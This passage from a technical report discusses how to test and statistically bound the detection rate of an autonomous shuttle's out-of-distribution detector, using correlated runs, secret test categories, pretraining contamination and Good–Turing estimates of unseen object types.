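*PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection* (2022) addresses the detection rate by bounding the error on unfamiliar inputs. Prashant and Easwaran obtain the bound by sampling from the compressed image features of a variational autoencoder, and check it with data from CARLA. The bound would be useful for the shuttle only if those samples represented the unfamiliar things on its streets.

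### Whether test novelties resemble real ones

Every method that uses chosen novelties has the same problem. The shuttle's engineers can test mattresses, costumes and canopies, but the next fatal failure may involve something that nobody thought of. A larger number of runs doesn't help if they all show the same things. Suppose the engineers use 10 unusual objects in 30 runs each. If the correlation $\rho$ between results for the same object is 0.5, the 300 runs are worth only

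$$\frac{300}{1+(30-1)\times0.5}\approx19$$

independent ones. Catching all of them would not even support a detection rate of 90%. Adding objects is therefore much more valuable than adding runs.

One partial solution is to have an independent laboratory choose the categories of test objects, keep them secret until the engineers have frozen the detector, and use each category for only one test. This stops the engineers from tuning the detector to the test and shows how much their own choice of objects inflated its measured performance. If the detector catches 98% of the objects the engineers selected and 80% of the laboratory's, the safety case should not use the 98% figure.

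Test data is harder to keep secret when a detector is built on a large pretrained model. Hodge and colleagues warn that the model's training data may already include the supposedly unfamiliar examples. A canopied scooter missing from the manufacturer's images could still appear among the web images used for pretraining. That exposure may help on the road, but the test then measures how well the detector recognizes known objects rather than how it responds to new ones.

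Outsiders can't think of every category either, so the laboratory should draw its categories at random from a broad list compiled from accident reports, insurance claims and road authorities' records of debris. If it draws 29 categories and the detector reliably catches all of them, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the detector reliably catches at least 90% of the categories on the list. The claim does not extend to things outside the list.

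In a better test, the manufacturer freezes the detector and then tests it on whatever unusual things its fleet meets over the next six months. Engineers can also use these encounters to estimate roughly how often the fleet will meet new types, by Good–Turing estimation. If the fleet records 1,000 unusual encounters and 60 of them belong to types that occurred only once, about 6% of future unusual encounters will involve a type that the fleet has not yet seen. If the detector catches 95% of the hazardous failures on known types, and the engineers cautiously assume that it misses every failure on a new type, they could claim a detection rate of about 89%, provided that new types cause failures as often as known ones.

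The estimate requires recordings saved at random, not ones triggered by the detector's alarms. It also depends on how people label the recordings. If they label a canopied scooter as "pedestrian", the count will not include canopied scooters as a type.
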